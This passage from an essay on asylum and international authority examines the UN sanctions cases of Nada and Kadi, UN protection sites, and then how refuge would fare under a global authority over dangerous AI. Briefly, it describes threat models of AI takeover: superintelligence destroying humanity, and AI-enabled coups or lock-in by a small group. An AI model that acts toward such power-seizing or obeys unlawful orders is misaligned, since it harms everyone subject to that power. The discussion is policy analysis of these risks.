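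In May 2005 Swiss prosecutors closed their investigation because they could not substantiate the accusations. Nada asked Switzerland to take him off its own sanctions list, but officials answered that they could not remove anyone who was still on the UN's. He then applied to the UN himself. It rejected his request in October 2007 and would not tell him who had proposed listing him or why. Italy, which had also dropped its case against him, asked the committee to remove him on 5 July 2008. The committee refused ten days later. In July 2009 the United States asked for his removal, and that September the committee took his name off without giving him an explanation.

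An ordinary state, Egypt, was also pursuing Nada. In April 2008 an Egyptian military court sentenced him in his absence to ten years in prison for financing the Muslim Brotherhood, a banned Islamist movement. He remained in Campione, where Egypt had no authority. Italy's sovereignty protected him from Egypt but not from the committee, which could close the only road out of the enclave.

In 2007, Switzerland's highest court compared Nada's situation to house arrest and accepted that he had no effective remedy, but held that it could not override the Security Council. The one limit it recognised was that the Council could not require a breach of the few rules of international law that nobody may set aside, and it counted non-refoulement among them. On that view, a state could lawfully refuse a Council order to send someone back to torture. This limit did not help Nada, because nobody was trying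 to send him to another country.

In September 2012 the seventeen judges in Strasbourg unanimously found that Switzerland had violated his right to private and family life and his right to an effective remedy. They thought Switzerland had some freedom in how it applied the ban, "admittedly limited but nevertheless real", and had not used it. For example, it had waited more than four years to tell the committee that its investigation had found nothing. Three judges doubted that the Council's resolutions left this freedom. Because the Court found that they did, it could avoid deciding whether the UN Charter overrides the European Convention on Human Rights.

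The Court rejected Nada's claim that he had been deprived of his liberty, reasoning that he could move freely inside Campione and that Switzerland was entitled to keep out a foreigner. He was like the person in Bauböck's room of double doors, whose neighbours each have a right to keep their own door locked.

### Kadi in the European Union's courts

The United States named Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of terrorism on 12 October 2001. The UN committee listed him five days later at the US government's request. The EU froze his assets two days after that, and Kadi sued.

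In 2005 a lower EU court held that it could hardly review a measure the Security Council had ordered. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling in 2008, holding that every EU measure must respect fundamental rights, including one that carries out a Security Council resolution. Nobody had even told Kadi why he was listed, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court's 'Kadi II' judgment* (2013). The judges annulled the freeze but left it in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. The European Commission obtained a summary of reasons from the UN committee, invited Kadi's comments and listed him again. He sued again and won in 2010. The Commission, the EU's Council of ministers and Britain appealed, with support from twelve other governments, and lost in July 2013.

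The final judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013), shows how little evidence the EU had. All the Commission had received from the UN was the summary, which contained five allegations. One was that Kadi's firms in Albania had passed money to extremists, but the summary named neither the firms nor the extremists and gave no dates. The judges found the other four specific enough to answer, and Kadi had answered them in detail. He admitted, for instance, that in 1992 he had hired a man with alleged links to bin Laden to run his charity's European offices, but he said he had no reason at the time to suspect the man of supporting terrorism. The judges thought this allegation might have justified listing Kadi in 2002, but did not justify keeping him on the list in 2008 without further evidence.

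They also held that the authorities had to prove a disputed allegation, and that Kadi did not have to disprove it. They accepted that some evidence might have to be kept secret from him, but said that a court must be able to see it. The listing failed because nobody had produced any evidence.

The victory did little for Kadi directly. The court could not change the UN list, which still bound states outside the EU. Inside the EU, a ruling that annuls a regulation does not take effect while an appeal is pending, so his assets stayed frozen. The UN committee removed him on 5 October 2012, nine months before he won the appeal. The UN Security Council's *Security Council Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Deletes Entry of Yasin Abdullah Ezzedine Qadi* (2012) announced that he had applied through the UN's own Ombudsperson. She had recommended his removal, according to the Associated Press' *UN removes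 Saudi businessman from blacklist* (2012).

Nada had also come off the list before he won in court. Courts outside the Council's control therefore provided only part of the relief. They declared that the two men's rights had been violated, which no UN body did, but the committee ended the sanctions. The courts probably mattered most through the pressure they created. The Council set up the Ombudsperson's office fifteen months after Kadi's first victory, when European governments risked losing more cases. Switzerland, Sweden and Germany had been pressing for a fairer procedure since 2005, so the judges do not deserve all the credit. Researchers could test the courts' influence by comparing how long people stayed on the list in places where courts would review a listing and in places where they would not.

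The EU judges could defy the Council partly because it had no power to dismiss them or reverse their rulings. The Council also could not have punished the EU without the agreement of Britain and France, which had vetoes and were both EU members at the time.

### The Ombudsperson

The Ombudsperson reviews requests from people and organisations to be removed from the 1267 list. The office collects information from governments, questions the applicant, and sends the committee a report with a recommendation. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone takes effect unless all fifteen members reject it within 60 days or one of them refers the case to the full Council. Kadi's lawyers objected that a permanent member could use its veto in the Council. But during the first Ombudsperson's five years, the committee followed every recommendation.

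Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia, held the office in September 2024. In *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*, Malanjum (2024) reported that the committee had decided 102 cases through this process, granting 71 requests and refusing 31. As a result, 66 people and 28 organisations had come off the list.

A success rate of 70 per cent suggests that the office can change the committee's mind and that many people stayed on the list without good reason, though those with weak cases may be less likely to apply. The Ombudsperson considers only whether there are grounds to keep a name on the list now, so some of these people may once have belonged there. The office does not review the original decision, even though, in Malanjum's words, the applicant "has not been accorded due process at the time of his listing". An EU court can declare that a listing was unlawful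 from the start, which may restore a person's reputation. The Court of Justice held in 2013 that the UN procedure, even with an Ombudsperson, did not guarantee effective judicial protection.

The office also depends on governments for information. In the two cases it completed between late March and late September 2024, seven states never replied to its questions. Malanjum reported that the office still lacked full autonomy from the UN Secretariat, and that the UN's cash shortage made it hard to plan trips to interview applicants. The office received no new applications in those six months, and he suspected that many listed people had never heard of it. It cannot help people on the Council's other sanctions lists. Its current mandate ends in June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*, and the Council, which the office is meant to check, could choose not to renew it.

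Political power offers another way off the list. Ahmed al-Sharaa was listed in 2013 as the leader of al-Qaeda's Syrian branch. He took power in Damascus in December 2024 and was removed from the list by November 2025. His former group was removed in February 2026, What's In Blue reports. The sanctions had become an obstacle for governments that wanted to deal with him, but governments have no such reason to delist an exile who doesn't run a country.

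### Witnesses in The Hague

An international body that can close borders to someone might also be able to protect people. The International Criminal Court, which tries genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, faced this question in 2011. Floribert Ndjabu and two other Congolese prisoners had come to The Hague to testify for the defence of a militia leader. They had spent about six years in prison in Kinshasa without trial. In court they accused the government of President Joseph Kabila of involvement in a massacre, and then asked the Netherlands for asylum.

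Congo had temporarily transferred the men to the court to testify, and the court's founding treaty required it to return them afterwards. Its judges decided that sending them back at once would deny them a chance to have their asylum claims heard. But the court could not grant asylum itself, because it had only cells in a Dutch prison and no territory where it could let someone live. The Dutch government at first argued that the men were not its responsibility because the court was holding them, but a Dutch judge ordered it to examine their claims.

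The three stayed in the International Criminal Court's custody for about three years while this continued. A fourth Congolese witness, who had testified in another trial, complained to the European Court of Human Rights about his detention. It declined to hear the complaint in 2012 because the International Criminal Court was holding him, not the Netherlands. In 2014 the highest Dutch administrative court rejected the three men's asylum claims. It accepted that they were suspected of crimes that excluded them from refugee status, and relied on Congolese assurances about their treatment. The Netherlands sent them back that July.

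The men may not have deserved refugee status. But even if they had, the court whose trial had put them in danger would have needed a state to take them in.

The UN's tribunal for Rwanda had the same difficulty with people it had acquitted or who had finished their sentences. Some of them lived for years in a guarded house in Tanzania because they were afraid to go home and no other state would take them. In December 2021 Niger admitted eight under an agreement with the UN. Within a month, after Rwanda complained, Niger ordered them to leave. UN judges told Niger to let them stay, but it confined them to a house and left them without identity papers. The UN could not enforce the agreement because Niger controlled the police.

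### UN bases in South Sudan

When civil war broke out in South Sudan in December 2013, government soldiers in the capital, Juba, hunted down ethnic Nuer men. Tens of thousands of people fled to the bases of the UN peacekeeping mission, which opened its gates. At the peak, more than 200,000 people were living in these protection sites, over half of them at Bentiu, in the north.

The people sheltering on UN premises had not left South Sudan, so they were not refugees. Their position was more like Haya de la Torre's in the Colombian embassy, because the government had agreed that its forces would not enter the premises without permission. In January 2014, peacekeepers at Bor refused to admit the information minister with his armed escort. The government was furious and accused the UN of sheltering rebels.

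The bases could not always keep attackers out:

- At Akobo, in December 2013, about 2,000 armed youths overran a small base and killed two Indian peacekeepers and some 20 civilians.
- At Bor, in April 2014, an armed crowd broke into the base and killed about 50 people.
- At Malakal, in February 2016, attackers who included government soldiers killed about 30 people and burned down much of the site. A UN inquiry found that some peacekeepers had abandoned their posts.

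These attacks killed about 100 of the people sheltering there. The sites almost certainly saved many more, although nobody knows how many. The people inside depended for their safety on both the peacekeepers and the government, which usually chose not to send its army in. The mission also needed the government's cooperation to operate. From 2020 it began to hand the sites over to the South Sudanese authorities, and by the end of 2021 only Malakal remained under UN protection.

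### Srebrenica

In April 1993, with Bosnian Serb forces surrounding the Bosnian town of Srebrenica, the Security Council declared it a "safe area". UN commanders wanted about 34,000 more troops to deter attacks on it and five other safe areas, but the Council authorised 7,600. By July 1995 a few hundred lightly armed Dutch soldiers were guarding Srebrenica.

The Bosnian Serb army took Srebrenica on 11 July. More than 20,000 people fled to the Dutch base at nearby Potočari, where the Dutch soldiers let in about 5,000 before closing the gate. Two days later, the Dutch made those people leave. Bosnian Serb soldiers separated the men from the women and took the men away. In all, Bosnian Serb soldiers killed about 8,000 men and boys from Srebrenica.

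The relatives could not sue the UN, because Dutch courts held that it had immunity and the European Court of Human Rights agreed in 2013. They had more success against the Netherlands. In 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court held the state responsible for the deaths of three men whom its soldiers had sent out of the base. In 2019 it held the state liable for 10 per cent of the damage from about 350 other deaths, because it estimated that the men would have had a one in ten chance of escaping capture if they had been allowed to stay.

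UN staff in Dili, East Timor, avoided a similar disaster. In September 1999 about 1,500 people took shelter in their compound while militias burned the city. Headquarters planned to evacuate the staff, but many refused to leave the Timorese behind. Their courage kept the compound open for long enough, but the Timorese found refuge only when Australia agreed to admit them temporarily and aircraft took them to Darwin.

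In all these cases, an international body without territory of its own had to rely on a state's land, and often on its soldiers too. If this is a general rule, there should be no case in which such a body sheltered people for long without a willing state. The closest to exceptions are places that the UN has governed itself, such as Kosovo after NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. The UN made the laws, ran the police and controlled the borders there, so it could have given refuge much as a state does.

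The UN administration in Kosovo could also lock people up. In 2001 its head kept three bombing suspects in detention after judges had ordered their release. That year the NATO-led force authorised by the Security Council held another man, Agim Saramati, for about six months on its commander's orders. Saramati complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which decided in 2007 that the UN was responsible for his detention and that the court had no power to review the UN's actions. People in Kosovo who feared the UN administration could still try to reach Albania, which it did not govern.

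## What would remain of refuge under a single authority over dangerous AI

A single authority over dangerous AI would have final power worldwide over who may build or run AI systems judged dangerous. Unlike the UN administration in Kosovo, it would have no border for people to escape across. No such authority exists, but some researchers think the world may need something close to it, and their proposals are detailed enough for us to examine how they would apply to a person who flees.

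### The case for an authority

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Cities would be destroyed even if only a few people wanted to do it whatever the penalty. Real bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and Bostrom thinks it was luck that these are very hard to make. His hypothesis is that if invention continues, somebody will eventually discover something that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world closes two gaps: states cannot reliably stop individuals on their own territory, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might one day give states a strong reason to strike first.

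Bostrom argues that if one person misusing biotechnology could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to go without close surveillance of its citizens, however much it valued their privacy. He compares such a state to a failed state that has become "a safe haven for pirates and international terrorists".

A reckless AI project, like a refugee, needs only one state to accept it. In the invented example of 32 independent states, each state had only a 5 per cent chance of accepting a fugitive, but the fugitive had an 81 per cent chance of finding refuge. If each state has the same 5 per cent chance of permitting a reckless AI project, there is also an 81 per cent chance that at least one will.

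Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned about AI. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so anyone who built it anywhere would threaten everyone. They estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, some other country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

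If the danger is real, leaving each state free to choose looks intolerable. Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. But his argument mainly shows that a ban would have to apply everywhere. The further conclusion that one body must be able to overrule every state's police and judges depends on assuming that some states would not enforce the ban and that no lesser pressure would work on them.

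### What people have actually proposed

Governments have proposed much less than this. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), countries would agree that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and that independent experts must be able to check developers' work. They would also agree to keep AI away from bad actors. The announcement does not mention a world authority, and Burnham said that elected governments should shape AI's future.

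The US government may not accept even this. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *'Rise to this moment'*, that President Trump rejects global AI rules. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

Scher and colleagues drafted a full treaty, while accepting that governments did not yet have the political will to adopt it. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern it. The treaty would ban training an AI model with more than 10^24 computer operations, a limit that some leading models of 2025 had already passed. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored building. The treaty would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect. If a state cheated, any member could respond, and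 as a last resort could sabotage or bomb that state's AI hardware.

The draft leaves punishment to each state's own law. It creates no court and has no extradition clause, but it would require members to offer asylum or humanitarian protection to whistleblowers who reported violations, and to their families, and to give them documents for safe travel. One precedent is a 1949 American law that let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families. So a treaty meant to bind every state would still rely on people being able to flee from one state to another. A worker who reported a secret data centre in China would need to live somewhere China did not control. The draft has no similar protection for people whom a government falsely accuses of breaking the treaty.

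### A researcher who flees

Suppose a government charges a researcher, Marta, with testing a forbidden training method. She admits the test but says it was permitted safety work, and that officials charged her because she had accused a minister of corruption. She escapes to a neighbouring country. Marta may be telling the truth about the minister and also know how to build something dangerous.

Marta's prospects depend on what kind of authority exists. An inspectorate would examine chips and training runs but leave states their police, courts and borders. A stronger body could issue orders about AI that override national courts and extradition law, much as the Security Council's orders already take priority over other treaties. A world government would have all the powers of a state. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, groups a formal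 world state with much looser "global governance" because supporters of both want international authorities to solve problems that separate states cannot. The distinction matters to Marta because it determines whether anyone may lawfully refuse to hand her over.

The table applies the four conditions of refuge to the harder version of her case, in which the authority itself wants her.

| | Inspectorate | Body that overrides courts | World government |
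|---|---|---|---|
| A way out | Yes, though governments track AI researchers | Yes, until the body circulates an order | Only to another province |
| A state willing to admit her | Perhaps, if it will risk pressure | Only one willing to break the law | None |
| That state's independence | Yes, in law | Not on AI charges | None |
| Safety from the authority's agents | Mostly, since it has no police | No, since local police must arrest her | No |

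### An inspectorate

The draft treaty is closest to the first design. Marta's own government would prosecute her, and the neighbouring country could give her asylum. If the charge was really a punishment for her politics, she would meet the 1951 Convention's definition of a refugee, and the neighbouring country's judges could decide for themselves whether it was.

Marta would still be worse off than most fugitives. Governments would monitor where people who had worked on restricted topics were employed. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so the list would be short enough for a government to notice easily if someone on it tried to leave. Every member would also have banned the same research, so she could not resist extradition by arguing that her conduct was legal in the neighbouring country.

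She might lose refugee status too. A footnote in the draft suggests that members could extend crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. Under another clause, anyone who trains AI above the limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". If states adopted the footnote's suggestion and applied the same assumption when deciding refugee status, an inspector's report might be enough to exclude her from the 1951 Convention, because exclusion does not require a conviction. Human rights rules against returning people to torture would still protect her.

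The draft also lets American and Chinese officials interview researchers, and suggests that the researcher's home state could oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. That is sensible for a researcher living at home, but it would let a refugee's persecutor oversee the interview.

A neighbouring state that believed Marta was in danger but worried about what she knew could try her itself. Austria's Supreme Court suggested a similar course in 1958 when it refused an extradition to Yugoslavia. The state could also let her stay and forbid her to work on AI. Either would serve the treaty's purpose, because stopping the research does not depend on where she is.

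An inspectorate would therefore weaken refuge from states somewhat but not end it. Marta would hardly need refuge from the inspectorate itself, since it could not arrest anyone. She would have more to fear from the two governments running it. If only China accused her, the United States might be glad to shelter her, since governments tend to favour refugees from their ideological rivals. If both wanted her, they could tell the neighbour that sheltering her amounted to "hosting" prohibited research, which the draft forbids. The Council could then call for sanctions or make the neighbour give up its AI chips.

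### A body that can order surrender

Under the second design, Marta's government asks the authority for an order, and the neighbour must hand her over even if its own judges believe her. Supporters could argue that extradition often takes years, and that a state might use the delay to learn what she knows. The authority might also be fairer than some national courts. If it dismissed political charges, it could clear her name in every country at once.

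If it granted the order, the third condition would fail for Marta but not for most other refugees. Someone fleeing religious persecution could still get asylum in a neighbouring country. Governments would therefore have a reason to accuse their opponents of AI offences, as some already accuse them of terrorism. Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, so the charge would be believable against many people who had never worked for an AI company.

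The authority might also seek to detain people who it thought were probably innocent. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb. He predicts, but does not recommend, that after a few cities had been destroyed the public would support "incarcerating a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter". If each plotter could kill a million people, a hundred wrongful imprisonments would seem a small harm by comparison. Asylum law would do little for the hundred, because the authority would be holding them for what they might do, which is not one of the five reasons in the refugee definition.

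Marta's only hope would be a state willing to break the law. Libya was able to defy the Security Council over the Lockerbie suspects for seven years because the Council applied only sanctions. The designers of an AI authority would want to prevent such defiance, since a state that could refuse to hand over Marta could probably also hide a data centre.

### A world government

If a province of a world government accused Marta, she could seek safety in another province, and the central government might protect her. If the central government accused her, there would be no other sovereign to refuse to hand her over.

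Some people have escaped notice for years within reach of a power that wanted them back, as fugitives from slavery did in the northern United States. The surveillance Bostrom describes would end this too. He pictures everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI examines the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. If this cost $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of global income. Bostrom acknowledges that people with unpopular beliefs could no longer find "refuge in anonymity".

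Elections might restrain such a government, but Ilya Somin argues in a Cato Institute essay that voter ignorance would be a worse problem under a world government than it already is in single countries. Voters would find charges involving AI especially hard to judge, because much of the evidence would be technical and some of it secret.

### Why such a regime might last

Bostrom warns in his own paper that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Past tyrannies eventually weakened or fell, so his warning needs a reason why this government would not.

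In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian regimes have mostly ended through succession, when less committed leaders took over from the founders, as they did after Stalin and Mao. Outside states helped to bring this about, because a regime with rivals has to let its future leaders learn from the rest of the world or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn weakens their faith in the system. In *What the Future*, a 2005 Econlib blog post about the chapter, Caplan concluded that politically "the great danger is movement in the direction of world government". He guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more.

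Caplan was mainly concerned with future leaders, not refugees. But exiles often publish what newspapers at home cannot, so a state that shelters them probably adds to the outside influence he describes.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI as capable as people could solve the problem of succession. A regime could record its aims in great detail, have unaging AI systems interpret them, and use AI police and soldiers that would not rebel. They concluded that such an institution could last for millions of years if it faced no serious outside threat, and that most of the world's major powers could create one together by agreement. They did not assume that it would be a tyranny, but if AI can prevent a regime from decaying internally, other states become the main human check on it, and a world government would remove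 that check.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes a nearer danger, that AI could replace many of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation people have always needed to seize power. This matters for refuge because soldiers have sometimes failed to enforce returns. In 1945, many Soviet citizens escaped forced return because American soldiers avoided the work or looked away. Automated guards would carry out such returns unless someone had designed them to refuse unlawful orders.

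The kind of regime these arguments describe has never existed, and Caplan had only a handful of totalitarian states to learn from, so his 5 per cent estimate should not carry much weight. The reasoning about outside states is more persuasive because it does not depend on knowing how likely a world tyranny is.

### Whether a narrow mandate is enough

Defenders of an AI authority can reply that controlling chips is very different from governing the world, because an agency that could only inspect data centres could not jail a journalist. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities and has not become a world police force.

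Scher and colleagues' stronger reply is that the present course is more likely to lead to tyranny. They think a private company will probably build superintelligence if nobody intervenes, and that perhaps one to ten people would control it. A superintelligence that obeyed them could give them military and economic power that no state could match. Plural sovereignty would then end anyway, and nobody would have agreed to any safeguards first.

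Anyone who values refuge should prefer an inspectorate to that outcome, but this argument supports only an authority that prevents superintelligence. An authority that built it would have the same unmatched power as the company. A 2023 proposal for a "Multinational AGI Consortium" would have allowed only one international body to develop advanced AI. The draft treaty mentions a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for eventually lifting its ban, so even a narrow authority might later become, or hand over to, a much more powerful one.

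The comparison with nuclear inspections is also weaker than it looks, because AI can advance through new ideas, which are easier to get than uranium. According to figures that Scher and colleagues cite, better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability to about a third every year. If this continued, after about two and a half years one chip could do work that now takes 16, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues' treaty restricts research partly to avoid this. But enforcing that restriction would mean watching researchers, so either way inspectors would have to monitor people as well as buildings.

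The mandate could also grow without most members' consent. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately change the boundaries of restricted research for up to thirty days. The Executive Council could amend the whole treaty by itself. Marta might plan a legal experiment that was forbidden by the time she ran it, and her neighbour would have had no vote on the change.

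### Safeguards

A right of states to refuse surrender would deal with Marta's problem most directly. It could come with a duty to keep her away from AI work and to try her if there was enough evidence. A dishonest government might shelter a guilty researcher and secretly employ them, but this risk is modest while dangerous AI needs thousands of chips, because inspectors would also be watching the chips in the state of refuge. The risk would be much greater if a clever idea and a few computers were enough. The right would not depend on making the authority act, since Marta would already be in the neighbouring state and the authority could get her only by pressure or force. The draft's examples of permitted force all concern hardware and facilities, but the list is open-ended, so a careful drafter would add that no member may use force to seize a person.

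Courts whose judges the authority cannot appoint could check whether the charge was true. Yassin Kadi won his case because European judges asked for evidence and nobody produced any. AI cases would be harder, since proving that a method is dangerous may involve showing it to judges, lawyers and experts, any of whom could leak it. Delay would matter less if Marta waited in custody, though an innocent person would then lose months or years. The main weakness is that judges cannot enforce their own rulings. A ruling would protect Marta only if the police holding her obeyed the court rather than the authority, so independent courts are of little use without a right to refuse.

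Enforcement would also be harder to abuse if no single government controlled all of it. The draft gives the United States and China a veto each, and its commentary suggests switches that would let each permanently shut off the other's chips. Suppose an order needs both governments' consent, and each would wrongly approve 10 per cent of political requests and wrongly block 10 per cent of justified ones. If they decide independently, together they would approve only 1 per cent of the political requests but block 19 per cent of the justified ones. Blocking that many would be alarming when the orders are meant to stop an imminent attempt to build superintelligence, but acceptable when they are for the arrest of people who no longer have access to chips. It would therefore make sense to let members act quickly against hardware and require unanimity for orders against people. Each government would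 enforce this rule by refusing consent to the other's orders. The rule would fail if both wanted the same people, as the Condor governments did.

The draft lets states withdraw, but this would do little for Marta, because the neighbour would have to surrender her long before the required 12 months' notice ran out. A withdrawing state must also remove or disable its large chip clusters, and the others could still attack it if it resumed dangerous work. These terms are reasonable for a ban on superintelligence, given that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and then tested a bomb. A separate treaty on surrender would be better, because a state could leave it at once while staying in the ban. This would weaken security about as much as a right to refuse would. The state would have to defend its decision alone, and if foreign governments could switch off its chips, they could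 punish it without military force.

A guaranteed territory of refuge would have to give up advanced AI chips entirely, and in return it could admit anyone the authority accused. This would bring together people with dangerous knowledge, who could talk to one another and to the outside world. Cutting off their communications and forbidding them to leave would reduce the danger, but would also make the territory resemble Campione, where Youssef Nada was safe from Egypt and could not leave.

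The authority's promise would not be enough to protect the territory, because the authority could later change the rules, as Henry VIII and Beijing did. The territory would need armed guarantors that the authority could not command, and those guarantors would be sovereigns. The territory would also have to choose whom to let in. If it had the same 5 per cent chance of admitting Marta as each state in the invented example, it would probably refuse her, and she would have nowhere else to apply.
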